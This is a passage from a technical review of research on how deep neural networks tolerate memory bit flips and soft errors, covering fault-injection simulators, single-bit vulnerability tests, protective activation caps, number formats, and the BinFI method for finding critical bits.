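The error rates are less realistic for soft errors. At the 2017 study's raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit, an unprotected memory that was never rewritten would take about 23 years to reach a bit error rate of 4 × 10⁻⁹ and about 35,000 years to reach 6 × 10⁻⁶. These are the lowest and highest rates that Reagen and colleagues found harmless for a whole network in a common 16-bit format. Low voltage can produce such rates immediately, but particle strikes flip bits only occasionally. The important part of the curve for soft errors is therefore the far left, where only a few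 bits are wrong.

The lower bound also covers only errors in stored numbers. Reagen and colleagues did not inject errors into the arithmetic circuits, though they describe how Ares could be extended to do so.

### Six networks and one chip

The six networks range from a tiny classifier of written digits to two large ImageNet classifiers. One, TiGRU, is a recurrent network that recognises spoken digits.

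| Network | Task | Layers | Weights | Activations | Error without faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNetFC | handwritten digits | 3 | 270,000 | 410 | 1.68% |
| LeNetCNN | handwritten digits | 4 | 600,000 | 45,000 | 0.9% |
| CF-VGG | CIFAR-10 pictures | 12 | 7.9 million | 250,000 | 10.17% |
| VGG16 | ImageNet photographs | 16 | 135 million | 15 million | 35% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet photographs | 54 | 25 million | 10 million | 31% |
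| TiGRU | spoken digits | 3 | 10 million | 200,000 | 3.6% |

To check the simulator, Reagen and colleagues used a real accelerator that some of them had helped to build. Whatmough, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *DNN Engine*, describe the chip, which has one megabyte of memory for weights and counters that record errors. The test network had three hidden layers of 256 neurons and read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. Reagen and colleagues lowered the voltage of the weight memory step by step, ran the full test set at each step, and then simulated the same average bit error rate in Ares. The two curves differed by 12% on average. (The abstract has Ares "within 12%" of the hardware, which sounds like a maximum.)

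The comparison is reassuring about random flips in a small network, but less so about large networks. The test network had about 334,000 weights, roughly 1/400 as many as VGG16, and was tested at error rates from roughly 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³, far above those at which VGG16 began to fail. The errors also came from low voltage rather than particles.

### Accuracy as the error rate rises

All six networks showed the same pattern when Ares corrupted their weights. Accuracy did not measurably change at low error rates. Above a certain threshold it began to fall, usually gradually, and at rates orders of magnitude higher it collapsed.

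With weights in the common 16-bit format, the highest harmless error rate ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for LeNetCNN. VGG16's limit is 25,000 times lower than the 10⁻⁴ that Reagen and colleagues had cited in their introduction as an example of what neural networks could tolerate. That figure came from earlier work on fully connected networks.

Part of the flat-then-steep shape of the curves in Ares comes from plotting the bit error rate on a logarithmic axis that covers eight powers of ten. On such an axis, even an increase in classification error that is strictly proportional to the bit error rate looks flat for a long way and then exponential. Suppose the classification error grew by one percentage point for every 10⁻⁶ of bit error rate. It would be up by 0.001 points at 10⁻⁹, 0.1 points at 10⁻⁷ and 10 points at 10⁻⁵. An increase of 0.001 points would be too small to see in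 a test set of 10,000 images, where one image is 0.01 points.

Counting changed predictions instead of wrong ones makes the early damage easier to see. *Automated design of error-resilient and hardware-efficient deep neural networks* (2019) reports that the share of images whose classification changed was roughly proportional to the bit error rate at very low rates, then grew rapidly and levelled off near chance. A few predictions were therefore already changing well before the steep rise.

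Geissler and colleagues' results are consistent with each flip causing errors independently. One flip in the sign or exponent of a ResNet-50 weight made about 7% of the correct predictions wrong. Ten independent flips of that kind should make 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%, of them wrong. In the experiment, ten flips made at least half of the correct predictions wrong in each of the three networks.

### Counting flipped bits

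A gap of 1,500 times between VGG16 and LeNetCNN suggests that VGG16 is extraordinarily fragile. But a bit error rate is a proportion, and VGG16 has far more bits. Reagen and colleagues did not convert their thresholds into numbers of flipped bits. With 16 bits per weight, the conversion is:

VGG16: 135,000,000 × 16 × 4 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 9 flipped bits

LeNetCNN: 599,500 × 16 × 6 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 58 flipped bits

Measured this way, LeNetCNN tolerates only about seven times as much as VGG16. The rest of the gap arises because VGG16 has 225 times as many weights.

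A larger network would have a lower threshold even if its bits were no more dangerous. Suppose a fraction q of a network's N bits are critical, and each bit flips with probability p. The chance that no critical bit flips is

(1 − p)^(qN) ≈ e^(−pqN)

If N is 225 times larger and q is the same, p has to be 225 times smaller to keep that chance unchanged.

An engineer choosing a memory voltage needs the error rate, because every cell is about equally likely to fail and a larger network therefore needs more reliable memory. But the rate is a misleading measure of how easily a single flip disrupts a network. Comparing VGG16 with LeNetCNN by rate alone exaggerates the difference about 200-fold.

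The remaining factor of seven may come from the difference in tasks rather than from the networks' design. LeNetCNN only has to tell ten digits apart, while VGG16 has to choose between 1,000 classes and is wrong on 35% of photographs even without faults, so many of VGG16's correct answers are probably correct by only a small margin.

Nine flips is also very few. Only three of the 16 bits in each weight hold the sign or the whole-number part, so on average fewer than two of the nine flips would land in those bits. The threshold for VGG16 is therefore close to the point where a single badly placed flip makes a difference. Finding out what one flip does requires testing bits individually.

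### Layers

Reagen and colleagues also corrupted the weights of one layer at a time, or of one block of neighbouring layers in the deeper networks. Within a single network, the highest harmless error rate differed by a factor of up to 2,781, the gap between CF-VGG's first fully connected layer and its fourth block of convolutional layers. Across networks, the highest harmless rate varied by five orders of magnitude and was lowest for the fourth block of VGG16.

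CF-VGG also has far more convolutional weights (7.6 million) than fully connected ones (270,000), so the same error rate causes many more flips in a typical convolutional block. This difference in size might explain a factor of tens, but hardly a factor of thousands.

This result differs from that of the 2017 study, in which fully connected layers were the sensitive ones, because the two studies corrupted different things. Li and colleagues compared layers using datapath faults, each of which spoils a single calculation in any layer. Reagen and colleagues corrupted weights, so an error in a convolutional layer affected calculations across the image, while one in a fully connected layer affected only one calculation. They also found that accuracy declined more gradually with errors in fully connected and recurrent layers than with errors in convolutional ones.

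Other groups confirmed that layers differ in how many errors they tolerate. *FT-ClipAct* (2019) describes a similar experiment with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, in which each layer tolerated a different fault rate before accuracy fell. In *EDEN*, Koppula, Orosa and colleagues (2019) found that data near the first and last layers tolerated fewer errors. Their error patterns came from real memory modules running at reduced voltage or with shortened access times. Such errors tend to cluster in certain banks and rows, unlike the evenly scattered bit flips in Ares, so how much they affect a layer can also depend on where in memory its weights are stored.

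### Number formats

Ares tested most networks' weights in two formats. The common format had three whole-number bits and 13 fraction bits, the shortest that all six networks could use without losing accuracy. Only ResNet50 needed the third whole-number bit. The other format was the shortest that each individual network could use without losing accuracy.

The shorter formats were consistently more tolerant of errors. LeNetFC, for which two whole-number bits and six fraction bits were enough, tolerated an error rate ten times as high in that format as in the common one. Reagen and colleagues attribute this to the missing whole-number bit, the same effect that Li and colleagues had found in the datapath. Clipping is less of a concern here because Reagen and colleagues had checked that the narrower range did not reduce accuracy.

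Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, later worked out how much a format should matter. They calculated the expected squared error in a neuron's weighted sum when each bit of its weights flips independently with probability p. For weights that are B-bit whole numbers and a small p, it is approximately

p × (4^B − 1)/3 × (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)

where the x's are the neuron's inputs. In a fixed-point format with I whole-number bits, the middle term becomes about 4^I/3, and the fraction bits almost drop out. Removing one whole-number bit should therefore cut the squared error by a factor of four. LeNetFC's tenfold gain is larger than that, which is possible because classification error does not have to follow squared error. Bacellar and colleagues also caution that independent flips are a "first-order abstraction", since real faults can hit several neighbouring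 cells together.

Using fewer bits per number does not always make a network more tolerant of errors. Koppula and colleagues compared 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit integers with 32-bit floating point and found that networks at lower precision tolerated fewer errors. Integer formats are usually scaled to cover the same range of weights whatever their length, so cutting bits removes the low bits, where errors are harmless, and leaves an error in the top bit as damaging as before. That would explain why lower precision did not improve tolerance, but not why tolerance fell.

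All these curves mix harmless and harmful flips, because Ares picks every bit position with equal probability. Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory*. They tested 16 models in three floating-point formats, flipping the same bit position in every number of a chosen part of the network. Flipping any one of the lowest four bits of bfloat16, or of the lowest 15 bits of single precision, reduced quality by less than 1%. A flip in the exponent was catastrophic. A network can therefore tolerate a very high error rate in some bits and almost none in others, a difference that a single threshold doesn't show.

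### Weights and activations

In separate runs, Reagen and colleagues left the weights intact and corrupted activations and hidden states. Activations tolerated at least as high an error rate as weights in most networks, and a rate up to 50 times higher in VGG16 and ResNet50.

Ares attributes the difference to the reuse of weights, which also made buffered weights the most dangerous place for a fault in the larger networks of the 2017 study. But reuse can't fully explain the difference for VGG16, because about 120 million of its 135 million weights are in fully connected layers, which use each weight once per image. VGG16 also has nine times as many weights as activations, so the same error rate flips many more bits in the weights. The 50-fold difference would put the threshold for its activations at about 2 × 10⁻⁷. At that rate, its 15 million activations of 17 bits each would have about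 51 flipped bits, compared with nine for the weights at their threshold. Measured in flipped bits, the advantage of activations is therefore closer to sixfold.

Geissler and colleagues found an even smaller difference when they injected one fault at a time in single precision:

| Network | SDC rate, fault in a weight | SDC rate, fault in an activation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| VGG-16 | 2.4% | 1.6% |
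| AlexNet | 2.2% | 1.3% |

They too attribute the higher rates for weights to the number of activations a wrong weight corrupts. The gap is probably small because in floating point one enormous activation is enough to ruin the prediction. In fixed point, the number of sums an error reaches matters more.

*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) reports that bit errors in activations can still severely reduce accuracy, as can bit errors in the input image, which Ares did not corrupt. Training a network with random errors in its weights made it more robust to errors in activations but not to errors in inputs. Training with errors in weights, activations and inputs raised the classification error on fault-free hardware from 4.62% to 9.16%.

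### Average damage and typical damage

Each point on an Ares curve is an average over many random fault patterns, and the result for a single pattern can be far from that average. Reagen and colleagues tested 100 patterns in LeNetCNN at a bit error rate of 10⁻³. The mean classification error was 12.2%, but the median was 6.8%, because most patterns did moderate damage and a few did much more. In the worst cases, the network tended to get about half of the digits consistently wrong while still recognising the others.

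In newer networks, too, the damage at a given error rate depends on which bits flip. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested 500 random patterns of bit flips at one fixed error rate in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights. Most patterns left its performance close to normal, but 26 of them (5.2%) made its text predictions catastrophically bad. When Liu and Chen replayed the flips from some of these 26 patterns one by one, they found single flips that could cause the collapse on their own.

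This affects how much we can trust a "harmless" rate. Even if 100 random patterns show no collapse, as many as 3% of all patterns could still cause one. Average accuracy may be enough for an engineer who accepts some loss across a million cheap sensors, but a car has only one pattern of faults in its memory at a time, and the average doesn't show how bad that pattern could be for its passengers.

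## Testing stored weights one bit at a time

Tests with random patterns of errors can easily miss the worst single flip. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong and colleagues searched for it by flipping one bit of a network's stored parameters at a time and measuring the accuracy after each flip. They wanted to know how much damage an attacker could do by deliberately causing a memory fault, but the measurements apply equally to a flip caused by a particle.

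### Relative accuracy drop

The 19 classifiers all stored their weights in 32-bit floating point. Eight read handwritten digits from MNIST, six classified CIFAR-10 pictures and five classified ImageNet photographs. For each flip, Hong and colleagues calculated the relative accuracy drop (RAD):

RAD = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

They call a weight vulnerable if flipping at least one of its 32 bits gives a RAD above 0.1, a loss of more than 10% of the original accuracy. AlexNet, for example, classifies 56.52% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a flip has to push its accuracy below about 50.9%. This is a stricter test than SDC, because a flip that changes the answer for only a few images doesn't count. But one dangerous bit makes a weight vulnerable, even if the other 31 are harmless.

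### Full tests and estimates

The digit classifiers were small enough for Hong and colleagues to test every bit of every parameter. They flipped one bit at a time and ran all 10,000 test images after each flip. Even the smallest network, with 21,840 parameters, required about seven billion predictions.

They estimated that a complete test of VGG16 on ImageNet would take about 942 days on their computing cluster. (VGG16 has 4.4 billion bits, so that would mean 54 flips a second, each tested on 50,000 photographs. The estimate probably assumes some shortcut already.) For the larger networks they therefore reduced the work in three ways:

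- **Images:** they used a random tenth of the test images from each class.
- **Bits:** they flipped only the eight exponent bits in the CIFAR-10 networks, and only the highest exponent bit in the ImageNet networks.
- **Weights:** they tested 20,000 randomly chosen parameters of each ImageNet network, repeated this with five samples and averaged the results.

Sampling the weights adds little uncertainty. If 47% of a network's weights are vulnerable, a sample of 20,000 will usually give an estimate within 0.7 percentage points of that. Skipping bits can only lower the estimates, because the test may miss some vulnerable weights.

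All five ImageNet networks scored between 4 and 15 points lower on the sample of 5,000 photographs than on the full set, which is far more than chance would explain. This gap probably has little effect on the shares of vulnerable weights, provided that accuracy was measured on the same photographs before and after each flip.

Exhaustive tests have since become possible for some larger networks. Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues report such tests on ResNet-20 and MobileNetV2 in *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026) report in *TreeFI* that exhaustive tests are still infeasible at ImageNet scale.

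### The share of vulnerable weights

The table shows 13 of the 19 networks. "Base" is a different small network for each set of images.

| Images | Network | Parameters | Bits tested | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Base | 21,840 | all | 50.24% |
| MNIST | Base, twice as wide | 85,670 | all | 49.97% |
| MNIST | Base with PReLU | 21,843 | all | 99.18% |
| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 61,706 | all | 46.80% |
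| CIFAR-10 | Base | 776,394 | exponent | 46.84% |
| CIFAR-10 | Base with dropout | 776,394 | exponent | 40.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 2.5 million | exponent | 47.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 14.7 million | exponent | 46.23% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 61.1 million | highest exponent bit | 47.34% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 138.4 million | highest exponent bit | 42.07% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 25.6 million | highest exponent bit | 47.82% |
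| ImageNet | DenseNet161 | 28.9 million | highest exponent bit | 48.95% |
| ImageNet | InceptionV3 | 27.2 million | highest exponent bit | 40.84% |

Apart from the network with PReLU, the shares range from 40.5% to 51%. InceptionV3 is near the bottom partly because it contains extra classifiers used only in training, so flips in their parameters have no effect. Without those parameters, its share rises to 46.5%.

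Neither doubling the width of the MNIST base network nor halving the width of the CIFAR-10 one changed the share of vulnerable weights much. A wider network therefore has more vulnerable weights, but in about the same proportion. This supports the assumption, made in the earlier comparison of VGG16 and LeNetCNN, that the share of critical bits is constant.

Hong and colleagues also report that all 19 networks had at least one weight in which flipping a single bit removed more than 90% of the network's accuracy. In their abstract they write only "most models", which may be the safer wording. The CIFAR-10 test set has equal numbers of images in its ten classes, so a network that always gives the same answer still scores 10%. For the base network, which normally scores 83.74%, falling to 10% is a relative drop of 88%. To lose more than 90%, it would have to do worse than a constant answer, which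 is possible but somewhat unlikely. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, a constant answer scores about 0.1%, so a network damaged this badly loses well over 90% of its accuracy.

In ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3, the share of vulnerable weights stayed almost the same when the threshold for accuracy loss rose from 10% to 80%, so a flip that damages these networks nearly always removes most of their accuracy. The damage varied more in the smaller networks. In LeNet-5, 47% of weights had a flip that reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and 40% had one that reduced it by more than half.

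*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the original study, found similar proportions of vulnerable weights. It used the same 10% threshold. It also used many of the same shortcuts, because testing every bit of a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10 would have taken 503 days. The vulnerable share was 48.27% in a small digit classifier, 40.12% in ResNet18 and 43.67% in DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. The paper reports 43.35% for ResNet50, but the counts printed beside that figure give about 38%.

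### Why about half the weights are vulnerable

Flips in the highest exponent bit, which is 0 in nearly every weight, caused most of the damage. As long as that bit stays 0, the stored exponent can't exceed 127, so no flip in any other bit can make the weight as large as 2. The next three exponent bits are all 1 in any weight with a magnitude between about 0.00003 and 2, so flipping them only shrinks the weight.

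The direction of the flip also mattered. Hong and colleagues counted the harmful flips in the sign and exponent bits of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and all of these flips changed a 0 to a 1. In the CIFAR-10 AlexNet, almost every vulnerable weight had exactly one bit whose flip was harmful, with 1,185,964 harmful flips across 1,185,957 vulnerable weights.

Nearly every weight has a bit that can make it enormous, but only about half of the weights are vulnerable. Hong and colleagues explain this by the sign of the weight combined with ReLU. After the first layer, the activations that a weight multiplies are usually zero or positive, because they have already passed through a ReLU. A huge positive weight then produces a huge positive sum, which passes through the next ReLU and outweighs all the other activations. A huge negative weight produces a huge negative sum, which ReLU sets to zero,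 so the network loses one of its features for that image but can often still classify the image correctly without it.

A positive weight can also be harmless if its input is zero for most images, since zero times a huge number is still zero. This may be one reason the share is often a little below half.

In LeNet-5, negative weights were also vulnerable in the first and last layers. The last layer has no ReLU after it, so a hugely negative class score can reach the softmax, the function that turns class scores into confidence scores, and rule out the correct class. For the first layer, Hong and colleagues suggest that a corrupted weight acts like a corrupted input image. Another possible reason is that programmers often rescale pixels so that dark ones are negative, and a huge negative weight times a negative pixel gives a huge positive product.

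The network with PReLU directly tests this explanation. PReLU multiplies negative sums by a learned factor instead of setting them to zero, so a huge negative value can continue through the network. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU with PReLU in the MNIST base network and changed nothing else in the design, the vulnerable share rose from 50.24% to 99.18%.

### Training methods

Hong and colleagues expected dropout and batch normalisation to reduce the share of vulnerable weights, because both training techniques tend to keep weights small. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard range. In the CIFAR-10 base network, the weights became smaller, but the share of vulnerable ones fell by at most 6.3 percentage points.

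Starting with a smaller weight makes little difference because the flip multiplies it by 2¹²⁸. A weight of 0.1 becomes about 3 × 10³⁷ and a weight of 0.001 becomes about 3 × 10³⁵, and either is large enough to ruin the network.

During prediction, batch normalisation normally uses averages and variances saved from training, unlike the local response normalisation that seemed to protect AlexNet's early layers in the 2017 study. The faulty value doesn't change these saved statistics, so it stays huge after rescaling.

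Training that targets the problem directly can somewhat reduce the share of vulnerable weights. Pranto and colleagues added a training penalty for weights where small changes sharply increase the network's error. The vulnerable share fell from 46.57% to 34.59% in their LeNet and from 40.12% to 33.6% in ResNet18, with little or no loss of accuracy. Training took about ten times as much computation for the CIFAR-10 networks, but applying the penalty only to the last layers of ResNet50 limited the increase to 18%. At least a third of the weights were still vulnerable in every network they tested.

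### Capped activations and low-precision weights

Capping the activations worked much better. ReLU6 behaves like ReLU but never outputs more than 6. When Hong and colleagues substituted it into the ImageNet AlexNet without retraining, the share of vulnerable weights fell from 47.34% to 2.8%, but the network's fault-free accuracy also fell, from 56.52% to 39.80%. ReLU6 cuts off many correct values because AlexNet's normal activations are often far above 6. Geissler and colleagues measured maximum values between 65 and 170, depending on the layer.

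To avoid this loss, Hong and colleagues set each layer's cap at the largest activation they had observed in it, much as Ranger did a year later. AlexNet kept its full accuracy, and 5.32% of its weights remained vulnerable. In VGG16, the same method reduced the vulnerable share from 41.13% to 12.14%.

Hong and colleagues point out that a cap on ReLU cannot protect the last layer, which has no ReLU. The last layer could contain all the weights that remain vulnerable in AlexNet, where it holds 6.7% of the parameters, but not in VGG16, where it holds only 3%. Most of VGG16's remaining vulnerable weights must be in earlier layers, where a corrupted weight can push many activations up to the cap at once. Geissler and colleagues similarly found that Ranger gave weaker protection against weight faults in VGG16 and AlexNet than in ResNet-50.

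Training a small network with ReLU6 from the start did not reduce its accuracy. The MNIST base network scored 98.16% with ReLU6 and 98.13% with ReLU, and its share of vulnerable parameters was 1.4% with ReLU6, compared with 50.2% with ReLU.

The other remedy was to change how the network stores its weights. Hong and colleagues tested a version of LeNet-5 with 8-bit integer weights and found no vulnerable weights among its 62,600 parameters. Accuracy without faults was almost unchanged, at 99.03% instead of 99.24%. The highest bit in an 8-bit integer is worth 128, so a flip can move a weight by at most about half of its range. In another version, most weights were either −1 or 1, and 1% of the parameters were vulnerable, nearly all of them in the first and last layers.

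*The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a test on real hardware, found the same contrast between formats. A single injected fault increased the range of the weights by a factor of about 10³⁹ in 32-bit floating point and about a million in 16-bit floating point. Such growth is impossible in 8-bit and 4-bit integers.

But the result of zero comes from one small digit classifier, so it does not mean that 8-bit weights are always safe. The language model that Liu and Chen could ruin with single flips also had 8-bit weights.

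### How often a random flip is harmful

It would be easy to read "47% of weights are vulnerable" as "47% of bit flips are harmful". But a vulnerable weight nearly always has only one dangerous bit out of 32, and a particle is no more likely to hit that bit than any other. For AlexNet, the chance that a random flip in a weight is harmful is therefore

0.473 ÷ 32 ≈ 0.015, or 1.5%

Hong and colleagues did the same calculation for the ImageNet VGG16 and got 1.32%. They describe this as a lower bound, because it counts only the highest exponent bit.

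Geissler and colleagues' SDC rates of 1.8% to 2.4% for a single weight fault support this estimate. In over 99% of those SDCs, the flip had hit the highest exponent bit. The rates are slightly higher than 1.5%, but Geissler and colleagues counted individual wrong predictions, including those caused by flips that would not reduce the overall accuracy by 10%.

If each random flip has a 1.5% chance of hitting a dangerous bit, about 47 flips give an even chance of hitting at least one. This seems to conflict with an earlier result that Hong and colleagues cite as evidence of tolerance. They describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that lost no more than 5% of its accuracy when random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) reported that result in *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, where they examined whether networks could be stored without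 error-correcting codes.

Luck can't explain the difference. If the weights had been in 32-bit floating point and about as vulnerable as AlexNet's, the expected number of dangerous hits would have been

2,600 × 0.015 ≈ 39

Any one of these could have cost more than 10% of the accuracy, and the chance of avoiding them all is practically zero.

Qin and colleagues trained their networks in floating point but stored each weight as a 16-bit whole number, which limits how far a bit flip can move the weight. They divided the range between the network's smallest and largest weight into 2¹⁶ equal steps and recorded which step each weight fell into. A flip in the highest bit moves the weight by half of that range, and no flip can take it outside the range. They chose this format because they expected a flip in the highest exponent bit of a floating-point weight to "totally destroy" the trained network.

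Qin and colleagues give their own limits as bit error rates. Their CIFAR-10 network kept at least 95% of its original accuracy, on average, up to a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. It had about 2.8 million weights of 16 bits each, so this corresponds to

2,800,000 × 16 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 900 flipped bits

The 900 random flips are fewer than the 2,600 that Hong and colleagues mention, but the conclusion is the same. In 32-bit floating point, about 13 of them would be dangerous. In Qin's format, about 56 would land in the highest bit of a weight, and the network still lost only 5% of its accuracy, so the average flip in the highest bit can't have reduced accuracy by much more than 0.1%.

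*FT-ClipAct* reports a much lower tolerance than Qin's for an unprotected AlexNet simulated in PyTorch, which uses 32-bit floating point by default. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 51.16% at a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-fortieth of the rate that Qin's network tolerated. The networks differ in other ways too, but the difference in number format should produce a gap in this direction.

Qin and colleagues also tried to raise the tolerable error rate by using one of each weight's 16 bits as a check bit, which reveals whether an odd number of bits has flipped. They set any weight that failed the check to zero, which usually does little harm because most weights are already close to zero. The tolerable error rate of the CIFAR-10 network rose 50-fold, to 10⁻³.

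For soft errors in 32-bit weights, the relevant share of harmful flips is 1.5%, which may still be too high for use in a car. At the raw rate of 20.49 FIT per megabit from the 2017 study, the 61 million weights of the ImageNet AlexNet would suffer about 38,000 flips per billion hours. If 1.5% of them were harmful, the failure rate would be about 570 FIT, while the limit for the whole chip in a car is 10 FIT. The raw rate is for on-chip memory, and the rate in main memory may be very different. The calculation also assumes no error correction. An ordinary error-correcting code would repair nearly all of these flips, because they would almost always occur one at a time.

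## Finding the critical bits without testing them all

Testing every bit is feasible for a small digit classifier but not for a large network. In VGG16, a single operation can output more than 3 million numbers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) calculated in *BinFI* that flipping every bit of those numbers, one bit per run, would take more than 276,525 hours for one image, or over 31 years. Testing another image would take as long again, because its activations are different.

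Protecting only the critical bits requires finding them first. Chen and colleagues, who built Ranger a year later, therefore looked for a way to find them without testing every bit.

### Estimating the average with a random sample

Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, introduced the usual way to choose the size of a random sample. Suppose there are N possible faults, of which an unknown share p is harmful. To estimate p with a margin of error e, a researcher needs

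n = N ÷ (1 + e² × (N − 1) ÷ (t² × p × (1 − p)))

injections. The constant t depends on the desired confidence and is 2.58 for 99%. Because p is unknown beforehand, researchers usually set it to 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

Ruospo and colleagues applied the formula to ResNet-20, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 268,346 weights of 32 bits each. They studied stuck-at faults. Each bit can stick at 0 or at 1, so there are 268,346 × 32 × 2 = 17,174,144 possible faults. For a margin of one percentage point and 99% confidence:

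e² × (N − 1) = 0.0001 × 17,174,143 ≈ 1,717.4

t² × p × (1 − p) = 2.58² × 0.25 ≈ 1.6641

n = 17,174,144 ÷ (1 + 1,717.4 ÷ 1.6641) ≈ 16,625

This is less than 0.1% of the faults. The sample hardly grows with the size of the network. MobileNetV2 has eight times as many possible faults but needs only 16,639 injections.

Such a sample finds very few of the harmful faults, however. In an exhaustive test of ResNet-20, 1.16% of the faults were harmful, as Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues report in *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks* (2025). A random sample of 16,625 would usually give an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of that. But compare the number of harmful faults in the sample with the number in the whole network:

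16,625 × 0.0116 ≈ 193

17,174,144 × 0.0116 ≈ 199,000

The engineer would know roughly how many harmful faults there are, but would have located only one in a thousand.

The same sample can't reliably rank the layers. ResNet-20's first layer accounts for 27,648 of the possible faults, so only about 27 of the injections would land there. With so few, the margin of error for that layer could be as wide as 25 percentage points. Ruospo and colleagues criticise earlier studies for using one network-wide sample to identify the most vulnerable layers or bit positions.

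### The monotonicity argument

Chen and colleagues call a bit critical if flipping it causes an SDC, which for a classifier means a wrong class. Their shortcut relies on the fact that flipping a higher bit changes a number by more. Suppose that a larger error in the number always produces a larger error in the network's output, and that larger output errors are more likely to change the prediction. Then if flipping one bit is harmless, flipping any lower bit must be harmless too. The critical bits would all lie above some boundary, and a binary search could find it without testing every bit.

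To state this precisely, let x be the change that a flip makes to the number, and EP(x) the resulting change in the output. (EP stands for "error propagation".) The argument needs

|EP(x)| ≥ |EP(y)| whenever x > y ≫ 0 or x < y ≪ 0

The signs ≫ and ≪ mean "much greater than" and "much less than". Chen and colleagues leave out changes close to zero because these rarely affect a prediction.

They checked whether each common operation is monotonic. Convolution multiplies an error by a weight, so a larger error stays larger. ReLU and pooling never reverse the order of two values. Batch normalisation applies a fixed formula, wx + b, during prediction, so it is monotonic too. Softmax is also monotonic, because the derivative of a class's output f with respect to its own score is f × (1 − f), which is positive for any f between 0 and 1.

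A chain of monotonic steps is itself monotonic, but an error in a real network rarely follows a single chain. It enters many sums with different weights, and later layers add the results, so some of the effects can cancel. Chen and colleagues therefore describe deep networks as only "approximately monotonic".

### The search on one number

BinFI searches the 0-bits and the 1-bits of a number separately because flipping them can have different consequences. In a positive number, flipping a 0 raises the value and flipping a 1 lowers it. Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the label of the most similar stored image. A fault that increases the distance to that stored image may make another one the nearest and so change the label, but a fault that decreases the distance can't.

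Take an activation of 6.5 in the format that Chen and colleagues used, with one sign bit, 21 whole-number bits and 10 fraction bits. Their totals imply that they tested 31 bits per value, apparently leaving out the sign. In 6.5, the bits worth 4, 2 and 0.5 are 1, and the other 28 are 0. Suppose that the prediction changes if the activation rises by 100 or more, but not if it falls. BinFI lists the 0-bits from highest to lowest and proceeds as follows:

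1. It flips a bit in the middle of the list, worth 128. The prediction changes, so BinFI marks this bit and all higher 0-bits as critical and moves down the list.
2. It flips the bit worth 0.125. Nothing changes, so it marks this bit and all lower 0-bits as harmless and moves up.
3. It flips the bit worth 16. Nothing changes.
4. It flips the bit worth 64. Nothing changes, so the boundary lies between 64 and 128.

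Among the 1-bits, BinFI flips the bit worth 2 and then the bit worth 4, and neither flip changes the prediction. It has now identified 14 critical bits, worth from 128 to 1,048,576, using six injections instead of 31.

Six injections is also about the average in practice. In AlexNet, BinFI needed 217,562 injections and the exhaustive test 1,111,970, so BinFI did about 20% of the work. The saving depends on the length of the numbers, as a test on VGG11 showed:

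| Format | Injections, BinFI | Injections, exhaustive | BinFI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4,296 | 15,360 | 28% |
| 32-bit | 5,531 | 31,744 | 17% |
| 64-bit | 6,660 | 64,512 | 10% |

If this trend continues downwards, BinFI would save only about half the work for the 8-bit numbers that many accelerators use.

### Where the order breaks down

Chen and colleagues use a small function to show how an error can violate the assumption. Suppose an error x reaches two neurons, one of which receives x − 1 and the other x. Both apply ReLU, and the next layer multiplies the results by 100 and −1:

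EP(x) = 100 · max(x − 1, 0) − max(x, 0)

Between 0 and 1, the first term is zero and EP(x) = −x. Above 1, EP(x) = 99x − 100. So an error of 1 lowers the output by 1, while an error of 2 raises it by 98.

The search could still miss a critical bit here, even though the larger error has the larger effect. If the output is the score of the correct class, raising it by 98 does no harm, while lowering it by 1 might leave another class with the highest score. If BinFI flipped the bit worth 2 first, the prediction would not change, and BinFI would never test the bit worth 1.

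If the 100 is replaced with 2, the larger error no longer causes the larger change in output. An error of 2 changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0, but an error of 0.5 changes it by −0.5. Chen and colleagues use this version to show how BinFI can miss a critical bit. They expect few such misses, because the order is usually wrong only for small errors, which seldom change the prediction.

Local response normalisation, which seemed to protect AlexNet's early layers in the 2017 study, can also reverse the order of large errors, so that the larger of two activations produces the smaller output. With AlexNet's original settings, it reduces an isolated activation of 10,000 to about 10, and one of a million to about 1.

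Chen and colleagues left this step out of AlexNet in their main tests. When they included it, BinFI still found 98.8% of the critical bits, but only 76.4% of the bits it marked as critical were correct. This would be expected if a medium-sized error changes the prediction and a larger one doesn't, because once BinFI finds a critical bit, it marks all the higher bits as critical without testing them. The method is therefore least accurate for networks with a built-in defence against large errors. It was more accurate in a small network with Swish, a smooth alternative to ReLU that dips slightly below zero before rising. There it found 98.9% of the critical bits, and 97.3% of those it marked were critical.

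### Results on eight models

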